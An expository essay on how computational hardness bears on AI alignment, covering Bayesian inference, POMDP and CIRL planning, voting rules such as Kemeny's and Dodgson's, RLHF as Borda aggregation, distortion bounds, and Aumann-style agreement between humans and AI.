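Cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner have often replied to hardness results by saying that the mind approximates Bayesian inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reject this as a general answer. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and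 1.

They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but they think this happens when the inputs come from a restricted domain in which the problem is tractable. So they want modellers to identify the restriction and show that it is realistic. Their argument is sound about guarantees. An agent could still rely on an algorithm that has worked so far without anyone knowing why, but its designers would have little assurance that it would work on unfamiliar inputs.

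### Restrictions that make inference tractable

The best-known restriction is low treewidth, which made the drug-prescribing problem easy. A Bayesian network's treewidth is measured on its diagram after linking every pair of nodes that share a child and dropping the arrowheads. The junction-tree algorithm groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes totals from one cluster to the next. With 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 5, each cluster has at most six variables and 2^6 = 64 combinations, so about 6,400 totals are enough. With a treewidth of 40, a single cluster can have 2^41 combinations, or about 2 trillion.

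Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, aimed to show that low treewidth is necessary for efficient inference as well as sufficient. They proved that no inference algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time when treewidth is unbounded, unless the exponential-time hypothesis fails. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in 2026, and Fortnow noted afterwards that bounds of this kind have lost their support but may still be true. Cooper's theorem assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect it.

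Other work still suggests that high treewidth is a real obstacle. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2008) proves that even for the most favourable family of high-treewidth graphs, no inference algorithm runs in time polynomial in the treewidth. The proof assumes a somewhat stronger version of P ≠ NP and a conjecture about graphs that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives reasons to think that deterministic algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth, although this also depends on a conjecture.

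Another restriction is on the probabilities in the tables. The encoding of a formula uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a randomised algorithm that approximates inference efficiently if no conditional probability is extreme. The condition limits the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's value can have as its parents vary. If flu raises the probability of fever from 5 to 60 per cent, the ratio is 12. For an "and" node it is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism makes approximation hard, and that inference is easier when the variables are really random.

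According to Kwisthout, this restriction only helps if the amount of evidence is also small, and exact inference remains hard even when every probability in the tables is close to 1/2.

### Whether the world meets these restrictions

A network with few direct connections can still have high treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (Gao, 2012) showed that random networks lose bounded treewidth while still sparse. But real systems aren't random networks, and many have parts that interact mostly with their neighbours.

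*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that limiting treewidth does little harm to how well a network represents real data sets, and may even improve its predictions on new data. Finding the best network under such a limit is NP-hard if the limit is above 1, but a developer might need to do this only once. A more serious concern is that the scores used to evaluate networks average over ordinary cases. A dependency that matters only in a rare accident barely affects the score, so a learning program may well leave it out.

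The ban on extreme probabilities is less realistic. Locks, contracts and computer programs follow strict rules, so an AI system that works with software faces networks much like those in the hardness proofs. If a designer changed each 0 in the tables to 0.01 and each 1 to 0.99 to satisfy the ban, the model would give a sequence of 100 steps that never fail in reality only a 37 per cent chance of success. The algorithm's guarantee would apply to the model's probabilities, which could be far from the true ones.

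### Planning with partial information

An agent that can compute every probability it needs still has to choose a policy. A standard model of this problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. If the agent always sees the state, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step.

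In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only clues to the state. A care robot that gets no answer from a patient may not know whether the patient is asleep or unconscious. It can wait, call an ambulance or knock on the door, and knocking is useful only for what the robot may learn. The best action can depend on everything the robot has observed so far. With two observations possible at each step, there are about a million possible observation histories after 20 steps, and a policy has to specify an action for each.

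Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that when an agent can't fully observe the state of its environment, deciding whether any policy achieves a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The agent's choices alternate with random events, much as two players alternate moves in Hex.

If the process can go on forever, the problem is undecidable, as Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999. This matters less if later rewards count for less. Suppose no reward exceeds 1 and each step's reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before. Everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003, so a program that plans only 100 steps ahead comes within that distance of the best policy. Such planning is decidable, though it may still be intractable. An agent that gives full weight to the distant future, as many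 utilitarians think it should, can't use this shortcut.

Planning becomes harder again when several agents work together but observe different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that finding a joint policy for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Because NEXP is provably larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, even if P = NP.

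The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which certain kinds of tile may not lie next to each other. Two agents each receive a random position on a grid, and each names a tile to put there without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. They can be certain of losing no points only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. In a grid of about a trillion squares, each coordinate of a square can be written in twenty bits, so a game with a short description can require an extremely long policy.

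The difficulty depends on how the agents affect each other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete if each agent's movements and observations are independent of the other's and their combined observations reveal the full state.

### An assistant that learns its user's goal

A person and an AI assistant have different information, because only the person knows what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases a formal definition of alignment on this difference. In the paper's game, a human and a robot both act, see the state of the world, and receive the human's reward. The human knows the reward function from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each candidate and learns more by watching the human act.

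The robot aims to help the human achieve their goal, rather than adopt that goal for itself. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, without wanting any itself.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But making two staples would lead the robot to infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the robot's choice.

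This game would fall under the NEXP bound if it were treated as a general two-agent problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this because the goal is the only private information and never changes. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and the goal, not each player's history of observations. This makes the problem exponentially easier, and the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for the goals.

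The number of possible rules is still a problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing. With two possible recipes, the human has 4^2 = 16 possible rules and the robot has 4 actions, so the coordinator has 64 options at each step. With ten recipes, it has about 4.2 million.

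Malik and colleagues removed this factor. Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step, so when it reaches the human's move, it already has the robot's planned response to each possible action. It can then calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly, and has to search over only the robot's 4 actions, however many recipes there are. The method also works for humans who make mistakes, provided the probability of each human action depends on its value given the robot's plan.

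The number of goals can itself be exponential. Thirty independent yes-or-no preferences give about a billion possible goals, and the robot needs a probability for each unless it can use some structure among them. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, makes the related point that these games remain difficult in the large state spaces of real tasks. (Nayebi attributes the NEXP bound to POMDPs in general, but it applies to the decentralised kind.)

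The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players with a coordinated policy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with real people. A user who doesn't anticipate how the robot will interpret two staples may simply make two staples. The reduction therefore makes the best pair of policies easier to compute, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting a person to follow one of them.

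### Fitting preferences to observed choices

An assistant of this kind assumes that its user has a reward function. Economists can test a similar assumption, that a person's choices are rationalisable, meaning that some ranking of the options would produce them. A program can draw an arrow from each chosen option to every option rejected in its favour, then quickly check for loops. A strict ranking fits the choices exactly when there are no loops. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea fails the test.

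Several rankings might explain such a person, perhaps one for mornings and another for evenings. Enough rankings can explain any set of choices, but Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proved in *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (2010) that finding the smallest number needed is intractable if there are no restrictions on the choices or on the menus people choose from.

Map colouring can be recast as the problem of explaining a person's choices with as few rankings as possible. Each country gets a menu listing the country itself, its neighbours and one extra item found on no other menu, and the person always picks the country the menu belongs to. The person therefore prefers France to Germany when choosing from France's menu, but Germany to France when choosing from Germany's, so no single ranking explains both choices. One ranking can explain the choices for any group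 of countries in which no two share a border. The smallest number of rankings needed is therefore the smallest number of colours needed for the map, and deciding whether three are enough is NP-hard.

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a more encouraging result in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011). Consumer theory assumes that shoppers buy the best basket they can afford, and one objection is that finding this basket can be NP-hard, as in the knapsack problem. Echenique and his colleagues proved that if some utility function fits a finite record of prices and purchases, then so does one that a program can maximise in polynomial time.

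Suppose a shopper with £10 buys 6 apples and 2 loaves when apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and 2 apples and 6 loaves when the prices are swapped. Let the utility of a basket be the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves. Both of her baskets score 10, and she could not have afforded a basket that scored higher. If goods are divisible, a program can quickly maximise a function of this form at any prices, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct one from any consistent record of purchases. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman extended the result to goods sold only in whole units.

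Some records fit no utility function on which more is better. If the shopper had bought 2 apples and 4 loaves the first time and 4 apples and 2 loaves the second, she would have spent £10 each time when the other basket would have cost £8.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different computations. Apesteguia and Ballester's is about an observer looking for the simplest explanation of inconsistent choices. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman's is about the shopper's own task when the choices are consistent. Their theorem implies that no record of purchases can prove that a shopper is solving intractable problems, so the hardness of maximising some utility functions doesn't refute the theory of the consumer.

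But it doesn't show that the shopper has the tractable utility function. An assistant that adopted this function would match every past purchase but could choose the wrong basket at new prices, because functions that fit the same past purchases can predict different choices at other prices.

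## Combining many people's rankings

An assistant that serves one person has to work out what that person prefers, but a system that serves millions also has to combine preferences that conflict. Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining many people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking or choice.

Arguments that AI can't be aligned with a group use two kinds of negative result from this field, which are easy to confuse. An impossibility theorem shows that no rule has a certain set of properties. An intractability theorem is about a rule that exists and always gives an answer, but the answer can take too long to compute.

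### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose nine people rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B (6 to 3), B to C (7 to 2), and C to A (5 to 4). Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so voting on one pair at a time doesn't produce a ranking.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result, about rules with four properties. Such a rule accepts every combination of rankings. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles. It puts X above Y if everyone prefers X to Y. And whether it puts X above Y depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other. With three or more options, the only rules with all four properties are dictatorships, which follow one person's ranking whatever the others want.

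Arrow's theorem does not depend on computing power. It holds even with nine voters and three options, where anyone could apply most voting rules by hand, and it would still hold if P = NP. The usual response is to give up one of the properties. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that in general it has to be the last one.

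*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses impossibility results from social choice to help argue that alignment is not well defined, and results from complexity theory to help argue that it is unsolvable even with a fixed target. Arrow's theorem gives the first claim only limited support. It shows that someone has to decide which property to give up, but the rule they then choose can be a definite target.

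### The Dodgson and Kemeny rules

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. The nine-voter example has none. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed choosing the option that comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring options on any of the ballots needed to make it a Condorcet winner.

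In the example, A loses only to C, by 4 to 5, so it needs one more supporter against C. Swapping C and A on one of the B, C, A ballots adds that supporter, so A's score is 1. B needs two more supporters against A, and C needs three more against B. One swap is again enough for each supporter, so B's score is 2, C's is 3, and A wins.

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, produces a whole ranking by choosing the order that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise judgements as possible. Nine voters judging three pairs each make 27 judgements. The order A, B, C agrees with 17 of them, from the 6 voters who prefer A to B, the 4 who prefer A to C and the 7 who prefer B to C.

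| Order | Agreements on A and B | On A and C | On B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C. Kemeny's rule lacks the last of Arrow's properties. Here it ranks A above C, although five of the nine voters prefer C to A. If B withdrew, the rule would rank C first.

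The same ranking comes from a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each head-to-head vote. The margins are 3 votes for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. Any ranking must go against at least one arrow in every cycle. The Kemeny ranking minimizes the total margin of the arrows it goes against, which here means going against only C's one-vote win over A.

### How hard it is to find the winner

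With many candidates, the arrows can form a huge number of overlapping cycles. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking and deciding whether a candidate has won under Dodgson's rule are both NP-hard.

The proof for Kemeny's rule starts from feedback arc set, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest arrows whose reversal would break every cycle in a network. It turns the network into an election by making each node a candidate and adding two voters for each arrow from X to Y. One voter ranks X first, Y second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, then X, then Y. These two voters cancel each other out on every pair except X and Y, so each arrow gives X a two-vote majority over Y. A Kemeny ranking then goes against as few arrows as possible.

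This construction needs many voters, but *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with only four. The three-voter case stayed open until July 2026, when *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proved that it is NP-hard too. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction that Peters simplified and published. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

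Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick left open exactly how hard it is to identify a Dodgson winner. A list of five swaps is a short proof that A's score is at most 5. Proving that A has won also requires showing that no rival has a lower score, and there seems to be no short proof of that.

*Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe) showed that the problem is complete for the class "parallel access to NP". This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time program could solve if an oracle answered one batch of NP questions, all submitted at once. For a Dodgson election, the questions would be whether A's score is at most 1, at most 2 and so on, and the same for every rival. The program would then compare the answers. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) reports the same classification for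 deciding whether a candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking.

The classification makes little difference to whether the winner can be computed efficiently, because if P = NP, the program could answer the whole batch itself in polynomial time. It matters more for checking the result. Even deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, according to *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021), so an auditor might have no quick way to confirm a developer's claim to have found the best ranking.

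### When the winner is easy to find

Faliszewski and colleagues thought these rules were unlikely to be useful in practice, because people should be able to check quickly who won an election. Their view seems too pessimistic for elections with few candidates.

Twenty candidates have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, but only 2^20 subsets, or about a million. A method called dynamic programming works through the subsets from small to large and records the best score for each. In the nine-voter example, the best orders for the three pairs are A, B with 6 agreements, B, C with 7, and C, A with 5. The program then tries each candidate in last place. Putting C last adds 4 + 7 = 11 agreements to the 6 for A and B, so the order A, B, C scores 17. Putting A last gives at most 7 + 8 = 15, and putting B last gives at most 5 + 8 = 13, so A, B, C is the best order. With 20 candidates, the calculation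 takes about 10 million steps.

The number of voters hardly affects this method's running time, because voters affect only the table of head-to-head results. A computer could easily find the Kemeny ranking of 20 policies for a billion voters, but might fail with three voters and a thousand policies. Kemeny's rule is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates but, unless P = NP, not in the number of voters. For Dodgson's rule, by contrast, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a method that runs in polynomial time when either number is fixed.

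Agreement among voters also makes the Kemeny ranking easier to find. Suppose that on every pair, more than two thirds of voters take the same side. If more than two thirds prefer A to B and more than two thirds prefer B to C, then more than a third prefer both, and so prefer A to C. Fewer than two thirds can then prefer C to A, so the large majority on that pair must favour A. Cycles are therefore impossible, and ranking the options by these majorities gives the Kemeny ranking. Madarasi showed that the problem is NP-hard when every pair splits exactly two to one, so the threshold is sharp. Ali and Meila, in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms, and found that the best choice in practice depended on whether the voters had a strong consensus, a weak one or none.

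When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still have an approximation guarantee, a proof that its result is always within a stated factor or distance of the best possible. For Kemeny's rule, theorists usually count disagreements, of which A, B, C has 27 − 17 = 10. One simple algorithm picks whichever voter's ranking has the fewest total disagreements, and that total is never more than twice the Kemeny ranking's. To see why, take the voter whose ranking is closest to the Kemeny ranking, and suppose the two differ on d pairs. Replacing the Kemeny ranking with this voter's adds at most d disagreements with each voter. Since d is no more than the average voter's distance from the Kemeny ranking, the total at most doubles.

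Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the minimum number of disagreements, although theirs is too slow to use. But a ranking with almost as few disagreements need not be similar to the best one. The ranking B, C, A has 12 disagreements, only 20 per cent more than the minimum, yet it puts the winner last. This guarantee may therefore be of little use to a system that only needs the top option. The section on targets for limited agents discusses when an approximation preserves what matters about the ideal.

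Dodgson's rule has a fast heuristic for elections in which voters far outnumber candidates. *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* (Homan and Hemaspaandra, 2005) uses the shortcut that worked in the nine-voter example. If enough voters rank a rival directly above A, each extra supporter that A needs against that rival takes exactly one swap, the minimum possible. With 10 candidates and 10,000 random ballots, about 1,000 voters rank any given rival directly above A, while A typically needs only about 50 more supporters, if any. The algorithm detects when the shortcut has worked and never declares the wrong winner. Real ballots aren't random, so the algorithm may fail to give an answer more often on them.

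### Hardness as a protection against strategic voting

Computational difficulty could also be useful, because it might stop people from voting strategically, which means misstating their preferences to get a better result. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example using Borda's rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Five voters rank the options A, B, C, five rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. A wins with 16 points to B's 15. If B's five supporters moved A to last place on their ballots, A would drop to 11 points and B would win.

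Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule has this problem. If a rule always picks one winner from three or more options, and each option can win, then some voter will sometimes gain by submitting a false ballot, unless the rule is a dictatorship.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested looking for voting rules under which it is NP-hard to work out which false ballot to submit. Instant run-off voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, is one such rule, and the problem is NP-hard even for a single voter. Under Borda's rule, the problem is easy for one voter but NP-hard for two who coordinate.

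These results offer little protection, because they concern only the worst case, and a typical election may still be easy to manipulate. With three options, a voter can try all six ballots. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved in 2012 that a random set of ballots often enough gives some voter a reason to lie, under any rule that isn't close to one of the few immune rules. The probability shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. Faliszewski and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the hardness results for bribery. If voters have different weights and different prices, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given budget can buy a plurality election, but the problem becomes easy if either the weights or the prices are small whole numbers.

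A better protection is to choose a rule under which lying doesn't help. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an AI's response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two a 6. If the system takes the average, the first rater can pull the result from 5 down to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6 whether the rater reports 3 or 0. Raters who want the median to be as close as possible to their own opinion can never gain by misreporting that opinion, however much computing power they have.

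### How RLHF combines preferences

In RLHF, the "voters" are the annotators who compare a model's outputs, and the "candidates" are whole texts. A model that builds its answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10^470 possible answers of 100 fragments. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with three annotators, and these texts have far too many subsets for dynamic programming.

RLHF avoids this problem because it doesn't search for the best ranking. Instead, a reward model learns to predict people's preferences by giving each text a single number, its reward. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a person prefers X to Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's reward minus Y's. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.

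Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to Borda's rule, at least with unlimited data and a reward model that can give every text any number. A text's Borda score is its win rate, meaning the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. If the fitted model predicted too low a win rate for a text, raising the text's reward would improve the fit, and if it predicted too high a rate, lowering the reward would. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates are therefore equal for every text. Predicted win rates rise with rewards, so texts with higher Borda scores have higher rewards.

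In the nine-voter example, A and B each win 10 of their 18 pairwise judgements and C wins 7. Training would give A and B the same reward and C about 0.45 less. The reward model would predict an even split between A and B, although twice as many voters prefer A. If developers replace individual judgements with majority verdicts before training, they get Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Here each option wins one, so all three tie.

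Borda's rule also roughly approximates Kemeny's. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that a Borda ranking has at most five times as many disagreements with the voters as a Kemeny ranking. So the NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule does not prevent RLHF from combining preferences in a way that at least loosely resembles it. RLHF must still find a text with a high reward among 10^470 texts, and reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

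### Choosing a rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose a rule for combining feedback, with the help of social choice theory, since every training method applies some rule anyway. In their example, 23 people rank three options. Borda's rule gives the order C, B, A; instant run-off voting gives A, B, C; and the ranked pairs rule gives B, C, A. They also want developers to decide deliberately whose feedback to collect and in what form.

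One of their proposals is to have a jury rank a short list of responses to each prompt, combine the rankings with a chosen rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to generate several responses to each user's question, predict how a representative group of people would rate each one, and return the winner. Ten responses have only 1,024 subsets, so either system could compute the Kemeny ranking exactly. However, the short list would have to contain a good response, and predictions of people's votes can be wrong.

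Which responses are on the list can affect the result. Suppose that a model in the nine-voter example also generates D, a near-copy of C that everyone ranks just below C. A and B had tied at 10 under Borda's rule. With D added, B wins 17 pairwise judgements, C wins 16 and A wins 14. A has fallen from joint first to third, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. This is a realistic problem for RLHF because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified training method that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This limits the effect of near-copies, but someone has to define how similar two texts are.

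### Conditions that reward models break

An axiom in social choice is a condition that a good rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the head-to-head majorities form a ranking without cycles, the rule returns that ranking.

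Borda's rule satisfies the first condition but not the second. Real reward models can violate both, because they can't assign each text an arbitrary reward. Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which compute a text's reward as a weighted sum of its features. They prove that training such a model with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with any of a broad class of similar methods, sometimes violates both conditions. This can happen even if a weighted sum fits each person's preferences exactly.

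The proof begins with three responses. The first has length 2 and accuracy 1, the second has length 1 and accuracy 1, and the third has 0 for both. Two thirds of annotators value length and accuracy equally, so they prefer longer responses. The rest also value accuracy but dislike length three times as much, so they rank the responses in the opposite order. Annotators therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. A weight on length alone produces exactly this spacing, so the fitted weight on accuracy is zero.

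If we add two more responses, one slightly shorter and clearly more accurate than the other, every annotator will prefer the more accurate one, but the model will give it a lower reward because it is shorter. This requires the data to contain many near-copies of the first three responses, so that the new pair hardly affects the fit. Unanimity is rare in real data, but a method that can contradict a unanimous preference can presumably contradict a large majority's preference too.

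Intractability does not cause this failure. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear models that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the eligible response with the most head-to-head wins. A response is eligible only if some set of weights would produce the ranking so far, with that response next, without overruling a unanimous preference. A program can check this in polynomial time. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm, which broke the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry training. The paper leaves open how to run it efficiently on a large number of responses, so the number of candidates is again the obstacle.

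### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much welfare can be lost as a result in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and the goal is to maximise average utility. Users choose between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with d equal to the difference in utility multiplied by β. At β = 5, a user picks the better response 99 per cent of the time if the difference is 1, but only 62 per cent of the time if it is 0.1.

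A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with only half the average utility that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5, and about 2.5 per cent of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses A, while the second chooses almost at random, with a slight lean against A. These effects cancel out, so every comparison splits 50–50 across users and the data don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A's average utility is about 0.025, while every other response averages just under 0.01.

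In general, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). This bound is 2.53 at β = 5 and approaches β/2 as β grows. The table gives Gölz and colleagues' bounds for large β.

| Method | Free choice of responses | Model must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
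| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and roughly β²/4 | at least exponential in β |

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game in which each of two models is rewarded for producing responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution can be a random mixture of responses. In the nine-voter example, the mixture is A with probability 5/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 1/9, and no other mixture beats it on average. A program can find the solution for a list of responses in polynomial time, but developers approximate it for all possible texts by training a model against versions of itself. At least on a list, the method therefore achieves the lowest possible distortion without solving an NP-hard problem.

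RLHF does so much worse in the last column because developers normally penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Suppose that almost all comparisons involving response A or B are against a third response, C, which the original model hardly ever produces. Most users value C highly, A a little and B not at all, but a tiny minority loves B. Because of that minority, B can beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. The penalty stops the new model from switching to C, so it produces B almost every time, even though nearly everyone would prefer A.

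This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the model usually produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF's distortion can still be exponential when the two match.

The minimum distortion comes from missing information, so asking people more questions can reduce it, but more computing power can't. In the example with β = 5, users who chose A over one response would be slightly more likely than chance to choose it over another, which is true of no other response. Two comparisons per user would therefore eventually identify A. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then maximise average utility, or give more weight to the people who are worst off. More questions take more of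 each person's time, and the amount of communication can grow much further when people have to agree on many values at once.

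## Reaching agreement on many values at once

In RLHF, information flows one way, from annotators to a model. People and AI systems could instead hold a conversation in which they each say what they expect and revise their views after hearing from the others. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how long such a conversation must last before everyone agrees about every objective. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

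The work builds on the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. Two people have the same prior if they give the same probability to every possible state of the world before seeing any evidence. If two such people each know the other's current estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence.

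### Agents with the same prior

Suppose a human reviewer and an AI system are judging whether a software change is safe. There are four possible situations, which both initially consider equally likely, and the change is safe only in situations 1 and 4. The reviewer can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. The AI can tell only whether it is situation 4. The actual situation is 1.

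The reviewer first puts the probability that the change is safe at 1/2. The AI learns nothing from this, because the reviewer would have said the same in any of the four situations. The AI has ruled out only situation 4, so it answers 1/3. The reviewer already knew that it wasn't situation 4, and repeats 1/2. The AI can now rule out situation 3, because there the reviewer would have used the AI's answer to rule out situation 4 and would have said 0. The AI therefore moves to 1/2. They agree after three messages, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the change is in fact safe and both give that a probability of only 1/2.

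Aumann's theorem doesn't limit the length of the conversation. Scott Aaronson found a limit in 2005 by asking only for approximate agreement, in which the two estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Two agents with the same prior can reach this in about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible states. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages.

The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates. When one agent announces an estimate, the other's next estimate may be higher or lower, but on average it equals the one announced. Spreading numbers out around a fixed average raises their average square. For instance, if the announced estimate is 0.5 and the reply is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. If the reply differs from the announcement by more than ε at least a fraction δ of the time, the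 average square rises by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and disagreement this large and frequent must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

### Agents with different priors

Nayebi drops the assumption that all agents start with the same prior, because people and AI systems don't. The model has N agents and M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective, such as honesty or privacy, that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree if, for every task and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

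All the agents use the same scoring function and disagree only about which state they are in. To represent two people who care about honesty to different degrees, the states would have to include facts about those people.

Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the reviewer gives the four situations 25 per cent each and the AI gives them 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, the prior distance, ν, is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3.

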